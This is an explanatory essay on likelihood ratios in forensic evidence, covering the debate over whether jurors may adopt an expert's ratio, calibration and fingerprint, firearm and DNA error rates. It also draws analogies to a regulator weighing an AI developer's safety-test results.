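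Two other texts say explicitly that the expert's evidence multiplies the prior odds. In a 1992 article on paternity cases, Robertson and Vignaux told experts to say "my evidence multiplies the odds X times", and said that the court takes its prior odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the blood or DNA evidence. In 2018, Alex Biedermann, Silvia Bozza and Franco Taroni proposed similar wording for a handwriting expert with a ratio of a thousand, who might tell the recipient that "my findings multiply those odds by one thousand".

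In both texts, the recipient is invited to choose the odds and is then given the multiplier, so a juror who followed the instruction would be using the hybrid equation. This is true even if, as a defender could say, these sentences merely explain what a ratio means. An expert who says "my evidence multiplies the odds" need not be denying the jury's right to disbelieve it, just as a witness who says that the car was red does not deny that right.

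The claim that no one had ever suggested the swap is therefore wrong. Robertson, one of the eleven people who signed that claim, had suggested the swap in 1992. Morrison's own reply also endorses it conditionally, saying that jurors who find the expert's choices reasonable and the test results adequate "can rely on the value" reported.

Gittelson and colleagues were right on a narrower point. Lund and Iyer acknowledged in 2022 that they knew of nobody who explicitly argues that recipients should not use their own likelihood ratio. They had found writers who told recipients to use the expert's ratio, or who didn't mention the recipient's. For a juror trying to follow that advice, the result is much the same as being told not to use their own ratio.

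### What Good's theorem proves

Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) argued in a *Commentary* on the 2017 paper that the likelihood ratio is the only logically admissible way to evaluate evidence. They relied on a theorem by the British statistician I. J. Good.

The proof assumes that the value of the evidence depends only on x, the probability of the evidence if the first proposition is true, and y, its probability if the second is true. If we add an irrelevant fact, such as a coin landing heads, the probability of the evidence and the heads together is x/2 under the first proposition and y/2 under the second. The value of the evidence must stay the same, because the coin has no bearing on the case. An irrelevant fact could have any probability, so the value cannot change when x and y shrink in the same proportion. Any two pairs of probabilities with the same ratio differ only in this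 way, so the value can depend only on x/y, the likelihood ratio.

With x = 0.8 and y = 0.02, for example, the ratio is 40. The coin halves the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.01, which leaves the ratio at 40 but reduces the difference from 0.78 to 0.39. The difference therefore cannot be a proper measure of the evidence.

Lund and Iyer found a small gap in Aitken and colleagues' version of the proof, which assumes that the coin is independent of the evidence and of each proposition taken separately. The proof needs the coin to be independent of the evidence and the propositions taken together. This stronger assumption repairs the proof, and Lund and Iyer did not dispute the theorem.

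They disputed what the theorem shows about experts and jurors. Throughout the proof, x and y are one person's probabilities. In a 1991 chapter that Lund and Iyer quote at length, Good imagines a judge sitting without a jury, to "avoid complicating the issue by discussing multisubjective probabilities", meaning the probabilities of several people. Under the theorem, an expert's assessment must depend on the expert's own ratio, and the assessment of a juror who has heard the expert must depend on the juror's own ratio for what they heard. The proof does not show that the juror should use the expert's ratio.

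The theorem also doesn't determine what the expert should say. If an examiner says only "match", a juror can still ask how probable that word was under each proposition, and the ratio of those two probabilities satisfies Good's theorem. Lund and Iyer hoped that forensic scientists would come to see the ratio as one possible tool for communication, and Aitken and colleagues thought the theorem proved them wrong. It supports only the more modest claim that an expert who wants to sum up their own view of how well the evidence separates two propositions should use the ratio, or something calculated from it.

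Aitken and colleagues would prefer to call the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight" of evidence and keep "value" for the ratio itself. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so independent findings with ratios of 100 and 1,000 have base-10 weights of 2 and 3, which add to 5. Lund and Iyer accepted this correction to their title.

### Should experts report a ratio at all?

By 2022 the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Both held that probabilities are personal, that there is no single true likelihood ratio for an expert to discover, and that the recipient makes the final judgment. Both wanted experts to disclose their assumptions and test results. They still disagreed about whether the expert should offer a likelihood ratio.

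Gittelson and colleagues argued that a court should receive the likelihood ratio as the summary in "every scientific assessment of evidential weight". They said that even an expert with no data for a calculation should consider how probable the finding is under each proposition. They feared that Lund and Iyer's criticism would give experts an excuse to keep offering categorical conclusions, such as declaring that a fingerprint is the suspect's, which depend on unstated prior odds. They added that a court is entitled to the best evaluation available, but not to a perfect one.

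Lund and Iyer's stricter view is that an expert who chooses one number goes beyond their expertise. They wrote in 2022 that a statistician can rule out models that do not fit the data but has no special authority to choose among the rest. They would have experts give whichever form of opinion has performed best in tests on similar cases, along with the results of those tests. The opinion could be a ratio, a category or the raw output of a computer program.

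The same argument applies to an expert who declares an identification, who has also made modelling choices and usually shows less of the working. Lund and Iyer ask for the same test results in that case. Their stronger point is that they knew of no one who had even tried to prove, by theory or experiment, that giving recipients the expert's ratio is the best way to inform them. The experiments on mock jurors give that claim little support, since people given a likelihood ratio for a shoeprint did not respond properly to its size.

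The latest international standard does not make the likelihood ratio the only form an opinion may take. *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (ISO 21043-4, 2025), from the International Organization for Standardization, sets requirements for interpreting findings in every forensic discipline, whether the opinion comes from a statistical model or directly from human judgement. It has examiners address alternative propositions based on the customer's questions.

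ISO lists four types of opinion: likelihood ratios, categorical opinions, explanations and estimations. An annex explains the likelihood ratio, but it is "for information only" and imposes no requirement. This is closer to Lund and Iyer's "one possible" tool than to a rule that experts must always report a ratio. However, the standard distinguishes several types of question, and different types of opinion may suit different questions, so the list does not mean that an examiner can choose freely. The standard's headings end with how the expert should express an opinion, and none concerns how a recipient should use it. A separate part of the series covers reporting.

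Supporters of likelihood ratios can work within the standard. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) advises laboratories that want to conform to it while using the likelihood ratio, which the guide still calls the logically correct framework. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance favours calculated ratios where the data allow. The Regulator describes this guidance as broadly compatible with the standard but more specific in places.

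### Deferring to someone who knows more

The other remaining disagreement is about trust. Gittelson and colleagues say that a juror will use the expert's ratio only if they agree with it or "trust the expert to do better than themselves". People often defer like this, for instance to a pharmacist about a dose. If the expert understands glass and the juror does not, it may seem perverse to insist that the juror use their own number.

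Lund and Iyer replied in 2022 that adopting an expert's ratio means treating all of the expert's modelling choices as facts, including any that the juror has not heard about. In 2017 they had gone further, seeing no basis for presuming that an expert's ratio would serve decision theory better than a juror's own unquantified impression, provided someone had explained the underlying information effectively. Their claim depends heavily on that proviso, because a juror can hardly form a sound impression in an afternoon of how refractive index varies between windows, and would often do better to rely on someone who has studied it.

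By 2024, when they renamed the hybrid equation "Deferential Bayes", Lund and Iyer had a better answer. They argued that jurors do not need to master the science, because they can look at how often the expert's method has been right. Legal scholars had been debating since at least 1993 whether experts should educate juries or juries should defer to experts. Lund and Iyer favored education, mainly about the method's record.

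The new name moves attention from the equation to the person using it. Lund and Iyer call a recipient deferential if they believe whatever the expert says, and rational if they believe only that the expert said it. This is a little unfair to their opponents, because the juror Gittelson and colleagues describe decides whether to trust the expert only after listening to the cross-examination.

Robertson and Charles Berger also co-wrote works that Lund and Iyer put on different sides of the dispute. Lund and Iyer list the 2018 reply among the works that recognise the recipient's own ratio, and a 2016 textbook by Robertson, Vignaux and Berger among those that envision deference.

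Deferring to the expert and applying Bayes' rule can also give the same number. Suppose a juror has good evidence that this expert reports a likelihood ratio of 100 a hundred times as often when the suspect is the source as when the suspect is not. The juror's own ratio for such a report is then 100. Multiplying prior odds by it looks the same as using the hybrid equation, but the juror has a reason for the number besides the expert's word. In 2018, Aitken and Nordgaard published a separate argument that jurors may use the expert's ratio in place of their own even when they and the expert have different background information. Lund and Iyer reject this argument.

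An AI regulator has a reason to trust a developer's analysis, because the developer usually knows more about its model than the regulator does. But the developer may also profit from a high likelihood ratio, and its greater knowledge makes one easier to produce.

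## When the expert's number can stand in for the recipient's

In their 2018 letter defending the use of an expert's ratio, Colin Aitken and Anders Nordgaard saw no difficulty if a juror has heard about an alibi and the expert knows how common a type of glass is. They called handing over the ratio "an excellent method" of transferring information. Lund and Iyer reproduced the argument in 2022 and found a mistake in the proof. The proof works with different assumptions, which a juror or a regulator needs to check before using somebody else's ratio.

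### The derivation and the two coins

Aitken and Nordgaard divide the background information into three parts. Call them a for what only the juror knows, b for what only the expert knows, and c for what they both know. Now imagine someone who knows all three, and who also knows the finding, E. Bayes' rule gives that person's posterior odds on the first proposition, H₁, against the second, H₂:

P(H₁ | E, a, b, c) / P(H₂ | E, a, b, c) = [P(E | H₁, a, b, c) / P(E | H₂, a, b, c)] × [P(H₁ | a, b, c) / P(H₂ | a, b, c)]

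The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | H₁, a, b, c) is the probability of the finding if H₁ is true and all the background information is correct.

Aitken and Nordgaard then cross out two terms. They remove a from the first bracket, on the grounds that the finding is independent of what only the juror knows. They remove b from the second bracket, because what only the expert knows has no bearing on the prior odds. This leaves:

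[P(E | H₁, b, c) / P(E | H₂, b, c)] × [P(H₁ | a, c) / P(H₂ | a, c)]

The first bracket is now the expert's likelihood ratio and the second is the juror's prior odds, so this is the hybrid equation. If the proof worked, a juror who multiplied the two would get the same odds as someone who knew everything that either the juror or the expert knew.

Lund and Iyer's objection is that two independent facts may stop being independent once we learn a third. If we toss a fair coin twice, the two results are independent. Suppose we then learn that both tosses gave the same result. The first toss still has a 1/2 chance of being heads, but if we also learn that the second was heads, the first must have been too. Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, give the general rule that observing a common effect makes its causes dependent. The derivation takes H₁ or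 H₂ as given in every probability of the finding, so it isn't enough for the finding to be independent of the juror's information before we assume either.

Aitken and Nordgaard stated one kind of independence, but the proof needs another, and in court the two usually can't both hold. Suppose a DNA profile is certain to match if the defendant is guilty and has a 1% chance of matching if not. A juror thinks guilt 50% probable, then hears an alibi and lowers this to 20%. If we assume the defendant is guilty, or assume he is innocent, the alibi doesn't change the chance of a match, and this is the independence the proof needs. But for a juror who doesn't know whether he is guilty, the alibi lowers the chance of a match from 50.5% to 20.8%. The alibi and the match are therefore not independent in the sense Aitken and Nordgaard stated, because both bear on guilt. They may have meant the kind of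 independence the proof needs.

### Conditions that make the hybrid equation correct

The hybrid equation gives the odds of the person who knows everything if:

1. the juror and the expert compare the same two propositions;
2. given either proposition and the expert's information, the juror's private information does not change the probability of the finding, so P(E | H, a, b, c) = P(E | H, b, c) for both H₁ and H₂;
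3. the expert's private information does not change the prior odds, so P(H₁ | a, b, c) / P(H₂ | a, b, c) = P(H₁ | a, c) / P(H₂ | a, c);
4. the juror accepts the expert's probability model, so that P means the same thing throughout.

These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, since two errors could happen to cancel out.

The expert's propositions may differ from the recipient's, and the difference is easy to overlook. A glass examiner may compare "these fragments came from the broken window" with "they came from somewhere else", while the jury wants to know whether the defendant broke in. An AI developer may compare two rates of harmful answers to its test prompts, while the regulator wants to know whether the model's overall risk is acceptable. If the prompts don't test for the main danger, a ratio of 20 for the harm rates could be of very little use in answering the regulator's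 question.

The condition on the juror's private information often holds. For example, if we assume that two pieces of glass came from the same window, or that they did not, learning that a witness saw the defendant near the house does not change how closely we should expect the pieces to agree. But the condition fails for the juror in the earlier DNA example, who knows that the defendant's brother was in town.

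The expert's private information is harmless if it bears only on how to interpret the finding. Suppose the expert knows that one window in 1,000 has glass like this. Before anyone compares the fragments, that fact is no evidence about whether the suspect broke the window. After a match, it makes the likelihood ratio 1,000 instead of, say, 10 for a common type of glass.

For this reason the third condition must leave out the finding, E. Lund and Iyer's printed version requires that the expert's private information add nothing even for someone who already knows E, which almost no useful expert knowledge could satisfy. The prior-odds bracket in Aitken and Nordgaard's equation doesn't contain E, so the stricter requirement appears to be a slip, and it makes the hybrid equation look harder to justify than it is.

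An AI developer could easily violate the correct version of the condition. Suppose its staff know of an incident during internal use that is ten times as probable if the model's risk is unacceptable as if it is acceptable. They leave it out of their evaluation and report an honest ratio of 20 in favor of acceptable risk for the test alone. A regulator with prior odds of 1 to 1 that the risk is acceptable gets 20 to 1 from the hybrid equation. Someone who also knew about the incident would start from 1 to 10 and end at 2 to 1.

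### Accepting the expert's model

Lund and Iyer's deeper objection is that a juror who adopts an expert's ratio also adopts the expert's modelling choices. This objection concerns the fourth condition. In the derivation, those choices must be part of b and c, which Aitken and Nordgaard describe as information that the expert "has". If the expert assumes that glass readings follow a bell curve and the juror believes they don't, nobody could hold both sets of beliefs, so the person who knows everything in the derivation cannot exist.

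Even mild doubt about a model can greatly reduce the ratio. Take the developer whose 595 harmless answers give a ratio of 20 at its own harm rates but only about 1.3 at rates ten times lower. Suppose the regulator considers the two pairs of rates equally plausible before the test. It would be natural to average the two ratios and get nearly 11, but this is wrong. Brümmer and Swart, who study whether two voice recordings come from the same speaker, show that one must average the probabilities first and divide afterwards:

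| Assumed harm rates | Probability of 595 harmless answers if acceptable | Probability if unacceptable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 0.051 | 0.0025 | 20 |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 0.743 | 0.551 | 1.3 |
| Either pair, equally plausible | 0.397 | 0.277 | 1.4 |

The resulting ratio is close to the lower one because 595 harmless answers in a row would be surprising at the developer's rates, even from an acceptable model, but unremarkable at the lower rates. The clean result is therefore evidence that the developer chose the wrong rates. Even a regulator who was 90% sure of the developer's rates before the test would get a ratio of only about 2.

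Brümmer and Swart conclude that a court needs a single ratio to update its odds, so giving it a spread of possible ratios does not solve the problem. This counts against treating Lund and Iyer's ranges as the final answer. But the single ratio depends on how plausible each model was beforehand, and the expert and the recipient may disagree about that.

### Does the proof assume its conclusion?

Lund and Iyer also object that assuming these conditions amounts to assuming the hybrid equation holds. They have a point, since the proof crosses out a term, and the second condition is the assumption that we may do so.

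Still, the premises of any valid proof contain its conclusion in some sense, and here people can often check the premises without already knowing the answer. A juror doesn't need to know any likelihood ratio to see that a sighting near the house doesn't affect the weight of the glass evidence, or that the existence of a brother does affect the weight of the DNA evidence. The conditions are useful as a checklist for a particular case, but they don't support Aitken and Nordgaard's general assurance that differences in background information cause no difficulty.

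The fourth condition is the hardest to check. A juror would need to know which modelling choices the expert made, including any that nobody mentioned in court, and have enough expertise to judge them. The people most tempted to rely on an expert's ratio are therefore the least able to confirm that they accept the model behind it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a regulator begins with odds of 1 to 1 that a model's risk is acceptable. It then learns that several months of limited deployment produced no serious incidents. It judges this record three times as probable if the risk is acceptable as if it is not, so its odds rise to 3 to 1. The developer then reports a likelihood ratio of 20, which it calculated by multiplying a ratio of 3 for the same deployment record by a ratio of 6.67 for a new test.

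The hybrid equation gives 3 × 20 = 60 to 1, which means a 1 in 61 probability that the risk is unacceptable. But the regulator has already used the record, so only the test is new, and the right answer is 3 × 6.67 = 20 to 1, or a probability of about 1 in 21.

The regulator has broken the second condition, because its own information overlaps with the developer's finding. For someone who already knows the record is clean, a clean record is certain under both propositions, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The developer has made no mistake, since its ratio of 20 would be correct for a regulator that hadn't heard about the deployment.

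A regulator that knows which evidence the 20 includes could multiply its original odds of 1 to 1 by the whole figure. Asking for the test's ratio separately would be better, especially if the regulator disagrees with the developer about the record. If it gives the record a ratio of only 1.5, its odds after the test should be 1.5 × 6.67, or 10 to 1. Multiplying its original odds by 20 would replace its own view of the record with the developer's. Either way, the 6.67 must be the test's ratio for someone who already knows about the record. If the test and the deployment would both miss the same rare failure, passing one makes passing the other less informative.

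Forensic scientists face a version of this problem called the criminalist's paradox. In *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, Sikorski and Gebharter (2025) discuss a scientist who uses the results of other forensic procedures. The principle of total evidence says that people should consider all relevant information when drawing a conclusion. Suppose a blurred fingerprint has a likelihood ratio of 10, and its examiner has heard about a DNA match with a ratio of 100. If the examiner considers both, the reported ratio will be 1,000, which summarizes the case better than 10. But jurors who have also heard about the DNA will then multiply by both 100 and 1,000, overstating the evidence a hundredfold.

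Courts can reduce this risk by keeping irrelevant information from examiners, as the guidance for England and Wales recommends. A regulator can't do the same with a developer, because the developer will have seen the model's deployment record first. The regulator would have to rely on the developer to list the evidence behind each ratio.

### The likelihood ratio of a likelihood ratio

The recipient can also justify using the expert's number without accepting the expert's model. This justification begins with the recipient's own likelihood ratio, in which the evidence is the expert's report. The evidence scholar David Schum, quoted in *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence*, likewise distinguished an event from a report of it.

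If the expert calculates the likelihood ratio from the true probabilities and always reports it, the report itself, treated as evidence, has a likelihood ratio equal to the number reported. van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, put this as "the LR of the LR is the LR".

The proof is short. Several different findings may have the same ratio, r. For each of them, by definition:

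P(finding | H₁) = r × P(finding | H₂)

The expert reports r whenever one of these findings occurs, and at no other time. Adding up the equations for all of them gives:

P(report of r | H₁) = r × P(report of r | H₂)

Dividing both sides by P(report of r | H₂) shows that the report is r times as probable under the first proposition as under the second, which means r is a calibrated likelihood ratio.

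Here is an invented safety evaluation with four possible results:

| Result | Probability if acceptable | Probability if unacceptable | Ratio reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful answers, mostly refusals | 0.60 | 0.03 | 20 |
| No harmful answers, mostly safe advice | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 |
| A few harmful answers | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Many harmful answers | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The developer reports a likelihood ratio of 20 after either of the first two results. It makes this report for 80% of acceptable models and 4% of unacceptable ones, so the report itself also has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.04 = 20. The regulator doesn't need to know which result occurred, because either would multiply its odds by 20.

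Calibration also limits how often a high ratio can mislead. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer show that the average ratio must be exactly 1 when the second proposition is true. In this example, the average for unacceptable models is 20 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 1, so at most one unacceptable model in 20 can receive a ratio of 20 or more. *Common or specific source, features or scores* (Boonstra, Meester and Slooten, 2024) gives the general limit, which is that at most a fraction 1/t of such models can receive a ratio of t or more. If a developer's past reports gave a ratio of 20 to a tenth of the models that turned out to be unacceptable, and there were enough of these models to rule out bad luck, its ratios would not be calibrated.

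A calibrated ratio need not use all the evidence. Boonstra and colleagues simulated DNA profiles for pairs of siblings and pairs of unrelated people, then compared the ratio from a count of shared genetic variants with the ratio from the full profiles. The ratio from the full profiles tended to support the truth more strongly, but the ratio from the count was still valid for someone who had only the count. Boonstra and colleagues also prove that using more information never makes decisions worse on average, although it can in a particular case. A regulator can therefore use a calibrated summary of a developer's tests and still have good reason to ask for the details.

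### What a recipient must believe about the report

The proof requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows, as Lund and Iyer pointed out in 2017. An expert's ratios will be perfectly calibrated according to the probabilities the expert used, even if those are wrong, because the algebra works for any probabilities. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer explain that an independent check means running the method on cases where the truth is known and counting how often each ratio appears.

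With enough data, ratios can come close to passing. van Leeuwen and Brümmer adjusted the output of a speaker recognition system using 427,375 comparisons of voice recordings, then tested it on about ten million later ones. On a measure that penalises misleading ratios, the average penalty was 0.375, compared with 0.370 for the best adjustment possible in hindsight.

Small samples are more dangerous. Brümmer and Swart tried adjusting a similar system using recordings of only three speakers, which gave 9 same-speaker and 27 different-speaker comparisons. The conventional method, which treats its best estimates as exact, produced overconfident ratios. Averaging over the plausible estimates, as in the harm-rate example, made the ratios more cautious when there was less data. Neither method could correct for differences between the recordings used for adjustment and those used for testing. A developer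 that has tested only a few models known to be dangerous would face both problems.

A badly calibrated ratio can still be useful. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) notes that such ratios may rank findings correctly by strength even though their size means little. In an example from *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022), every score is ten times too large, so a score of 10 corresponds to a true ratio of 1. A recipient who knows this can divide by ten, but one who applies the hybrid equation to the uncorrected score will treat worthless evidence as moderately strong.

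A recipient who has good reason to believe that an expert's likelihood ratio is calibrated can multiply their prior odds by it without understanding or accepting the expert's model, even if the expert has private information about the case. The resulting odds will be right given what the recipient knows, though not given all the facts.

But the expert and the recipient must still be comparing the same propositions, and the recipient's other information must not change the probability of the report under either one. A DNA laboratory's ratios could be calibrated across thousands of cases and still be far too high for a juror who knows about the brother. Calibration doesn't prevent double counting either. The developer's ratio of 20 for the deployment record and the test may be perfectly calibrated, but a regulator whose prior odds of 3 already reflect the record would still be wrong to multiply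 them by 20.

Calibration also depends on how the expert decides what to report. Suppose the developer in the table rounds up and reports 20 after a few harmful answers as well as after none. It now reports 20 for 96% of acceptable models and 20% of unacceptable ones, so the report's true ratio is 4.8. Even when the test produces no harmful answers and the developer has calculated the 20 correctly, the regulator should multiply by only 4.8, because it can't tell this 20 from a rounded one. Choosing which tests to disclose can also break calibration.

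A speaker recognition program applies the same procedure to test recordings and recordings from real cases, so its test results are a reasonable guide to how it will perform in court. But a developer's staff know when a report will decide whether their model can be released, and they may treat it differently from a trial run.

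## How a recipient should weigh a report: fingerprints and a disputed DNA sample

A recipient who doesn't know whether an expert's ratios are calibrated can still learn from them, but has to work out how much weight to give each report. Peter Morris described a way to do this in *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974), decades before Lund and Iyer criticised the hybrid equation. The decision maker treats the expert's opinion as data and works out their own likelihood ratio for it. Morris presented this as the first theory of using experts that was fully consistent with the view that probability is personal.

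Morris also proved, in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), that a decision maker can take a shortcut with a calibrated expert by multiplying their own prior probabilities by the expert's probabilities. This resembles the hybrid equation, except that Morris's expert gives probabilities for the unknown quantity itself instead of a likelihood ratio. Morris's shortcut can also count evidence twice. If someone thinks the odds of rain are 4 to 1 and a calibrated forecaster says the same, multiplying gives 16 to 1, even if both looked at the same satellite picture.

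A later paper, *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*, objected that decision makers who use Morris's shortcut can't take account of how far their own assessment and the expert's depend on each other. It argued that to calibrate the expert properly, they have to judge how probable the expert's opinion would be in each case, which is the work the shortcut was supposed to save.

### What "identification" is worth

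Lund and Iyer applied Morris's general method to fingerprints in 2024. In their example, police find a print on a doorknob after a burglary, and an examiner called Bert compares it with a suspect's. Bert can answer "identification", "inconclusive" or "exclusion", and he says "identification". Alice, who knows nothing about fingerprint work, has to weigh his answer.

Alice needs to know how probable it is that Bert would say "identification" if the print is the suspect's, and how probable if it is someone else's. With no record of his past answers, she considers every set of rates at which he might give the three answers. She discards the sets in which he has no skill, such as those in which he identifies different-source pairs more often than same-source pairs, and treats the rest as equally plausible. Averaged over the remaining sets, he identifies 8/15 of same-source pairs and 2/15 of different-source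 pairs, so his "identification" gives her a likelihood ratio of only 4.

Few real jurors would be this sceptical, and Lund and Iyer call Alice's starting beliefs placeholders, not recommendations. They say Bert would hardly change her mind by explaining his method, because she can't tell from the technical details how often he is right. That is slightly overstated, because an explanation can expose a mistake, as the examiner's written reasoning eventually did in *R v T*.

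Bert then gives Alice some validation data. The figures come from a "black-box" study, in which researchers give examiners pairs of prints whose sources the researchers know, and record the answers without asking how the examiners reached them. The last column shows what each answer is worth to Alice once she has seen the data:

| Examiner's answer | Same-source pairs | Different-source pairs | Alice's ratio for "same source" |
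|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 3,663 | 6 | 358 |
| Inconclusive | 1,856 | 455 | 2.8 |
| Exclusion | 450 | 3,622 | 1/12 |
| Total | 5,969 | 4,083 | |

For an identification, the rates in the study give a slightly higher ratio:

(3,663 / 5,969) ÷ (6 / 4,083) ≈ 418

Alice's ratio is lower because her starting beliefs have the same effect as adding one more result to each of the six cells:

(3,664 / 5,972) ÷ (7 / 4,086) ≈ 358

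One more correct identification among thousands makes almost no difference, but a seventh false identification raises the error rate by a sixth. Six errors are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and Alice's figure is lower to allow for that. If the study had been ten times larger with the same rates, her ratio would have been about 411.

The same adjustment prevents a small study with no errors from seeming perfect. Suppose examiners identified 61 of 100 same-source pairs and none of 100 different-source pairs. The observed ratio would be infinite, but Alice's would be about 62.

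With enough data, the choice of starting beliefs matters much less. A more trusting recipient might expect examiners to identify 60% of same-source pairs and 1% of different-source pairs, and hold each belief as firmly as if it came from 100 tests. For this recipient, an identification has a likelihood ratio of 60 before the study and about 367 after it. Alice's ratio rises from 4 to 358, so the study nearly eliminates their initial fifteenfold disagreement.

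Lund and Iyer conclude that people should stop asking whether a method "has been validated", as if it became validated at some number of tests. Alice's ratios for "inconclusive" and "exclusion" hardly change after about 500 tests, while her ratio for "identification" is still rising after 5,000. More extreme ratios generally need more data to support them.

Alice also assumes that the tests represent Bert's work on this print, but the table pools many examiners' results and covers only prints they had rated good enough for an identification. A juror faced with a smudged print or an unusually careless examiner would need a different table. Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to publish their results with one row per test, showing its conditions and outcome, instead of a single error rate that averages over easy and hard cases. They admit that people are unlikely to do Alice's calculations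 explicitly, but think recipients should still give an opinion little weight without good evidence of how the expert has performed.

### When an expert's words mislead

The examiners in the fingerprint study wrongly excluded about one same-source pair in 13, so an exclusion is not conclusive. Someone who starts with odds of 100 to 1 that the suspect left the print should still have odds of about 8 to 1 after an examiner reports an exclusion.

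An answer of "inconclusive" can be evidence for or against a common source. In the fingerprint study it modestly favoured a common source, but in a study of cartridge cases, the metal shells that a gun ejects, it strongly favoured different guns. According to Lund and Iyer, examiners in that study answered "inconclusive" in 11 of 1,090 same-gun comparisons (1%) and 735 of 2,180 different-gun comparisons (34%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1/33 for "same gun". A juror who began with odds of 10 to 1 that the defendant's gun fired the cartridge should therefore end with about 1 to 3, but would stay at 10 to 1 if they took "inconclusive" to mean "no information".

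Laboratory rules may explain part of this. They can restrict when examiners may declare that two cartridges came from different guns, so examiners have to answer "inconclusive" for some pairs that they think are different.

The ratio also depends on the gun. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) had 228 examiners make 1,811 comparisons using two models of pistol. For the Beretta, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 56 of 454 same-gun comparisons and 178 of 451 different-gun comparisons, a ratio of about 1/3. For the HiPoint, the counts were 3 of 457 and 145 of 449, or about 1/49. Some examiners often called different-gun pairs inconclusive, while others rarely or never did. Guyll and colleagues recommend that prosecutors disclose inconclusive results to the defence, because such results can be evidence of innocence.

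Validation data can also go out of date if examiners change their standards. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* models fingerprint examiners as declaring an identification whenever two prints are similar enough. At the standard that fits the black-box study, an identification has a likelihood ratio of about 500 in this model. If examiners accept somewhat less similar prints, they identify 88% of same-source pairs but also 2.2% of different-source pairs, and the ratio falls to 38.7. They would still report an "identification", and a juror who relied on Alice's 358 would overstate the evidence about ninefold.

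### Numbers, ranges and rival experts

Suppose Bert reports a likelihood ratio of a billion instead of saying "identification". Alice doesn't know what ratios Bert usually reports, so Lund and Iyer give her very vague expectations. She expects something around 100,000 if the prints share a source and around 1/100,000 if they don't, but would not be surprised by values billions of times larger or smaller. Her own likelihood ratio for Bert's report is then only about 2. With these expectations, it would not exceed about 2 whatever number he reported.

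Validation data makes Bert more persuasive, but Alice may still not accept his number. Lund and Iyer imagine tests in which Bert's ratios centre on 100 million for same-source pairs and on about 1 in 3 trillion for different-source pairs, with a wide spread around each. Even after an unlimited number of such tests, Alice would treat a reported ratio of a billion as a ratio of only about 10,000. She would learn from the tests that Bert can tell the two kinds of pair apart, but also that his reported ratio overstates the evidence by a factor of about 100,000.

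Experts sometimes report a range for the likelihood ratio, such as 100 million to 10 billion. Charles Berger and Klaas Slooten, who support likelihood ratios, have challenged anyone who does this to show how a recipient should update on a range. Someone using the hybrid equation would get a range of posterior odds, and the two ends might lead to opposite decisions. Alice instead asks how probable it is that Bert would report this range under each proposition, which gives her a single ratio that may fall outside his range. If tests showed that he gives wider ranges for same-source pairs, the width would be evidence too. Lund and Iyer still don't recommend ranges, because a single number or category is easier to compare with past results.

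Now suppose that the defence hires Carla, who examines the same prints and reports a ratio of 30, while Bert reports 100. Alice can't adopt both figures. She asks how probable this pair of reports would be under each proposition, and Lund and Iyer calculate that, without any validation data, it is worth 4.35 to her. (Their appendix prints two different versions of her starting beliefs, so the exact figure matters little.)

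They then supply test results in which the two experts' ratios tend to rise and fall together. With unlimited data of this kind, the two reports together would give a likelihood ratio of about 10. That is less than either expert's ratio and far less than the 3,000 Alice would get by multiplying them, which would count the same fingerprint twice.

### How mistakes limit a ratio

As the *Adams* figures illustrated, a laboratory's mistakes can matter more than the chance of a coincidental match, but courts have paid much more attention to coincidence. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, showed how to include both. Let c be the probability that another person's profile would match by coincidence, and f the probability that the laboratory would report a match between two profiles that differ. If the laboratory is certain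 to report a true match, then:

Likelihood ratio of a reported match = 1 / [c + f × (1 − c)]

The denominator adds up the two ways in which an innocent person can receive a report of a match. That person's profile matches with probability c. If it doesn't, which has probability 1 − c, the laboratory may still report a match with probability f. The formula gives these ratios:

| Chance of a false positive | Coincidence 1 in 1,000 | Coincidence 1 in a billion |
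|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 909 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 91 | 100 |

However rare the profile, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/f, where f is the chance of a false positive. If f is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is about 1,000 whether the probability of a coincidental match is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Testing more of the genome makes a coincidence less likely, but it barely strengthens the evidence unless the laboratory also makes fewer mistakes.

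This matters most when little else points to the suspect. If police find someone by searching a large database, the prior odds that this person left the DNA might be 1 to 1,000. A likelihood ratio of a billion would raise those odds to a million to 1, but a ratio of 1,000 would raise them only to even odds.

Thompson, Taroni and Aitken also describe a "false positive fallacy", similar to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which people take a 1% false-positive rate to mean that a reported match is 99% likely to be real. Suppose police test people whose odds of having the right profile are 1 to 1,000. For each person who has it, the laboratory will wrongly report matches for about ten who don't, so a reported match has about a 1 in 11 chance of being real.

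Such mistakes have sent people to prison. In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of raping an eleven-year-old girl, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA from her attacker's, and the mixture looked like Durham's profile. He was sentenced to 3,000 years and released in 1997, after further DNA tests excluded him.

Repeating a test reduces the risk of a false positive, but by less if both tests can go wrong for the same reason. Two independent tests that each have a 1 in 100 chance of a false positive would both give false positives only once in 10,000 times. But if a sample is already contaminated when the laboratory divides it, both tests will give the same wrong answer, and a second analyst may repeat the first one's misreading.

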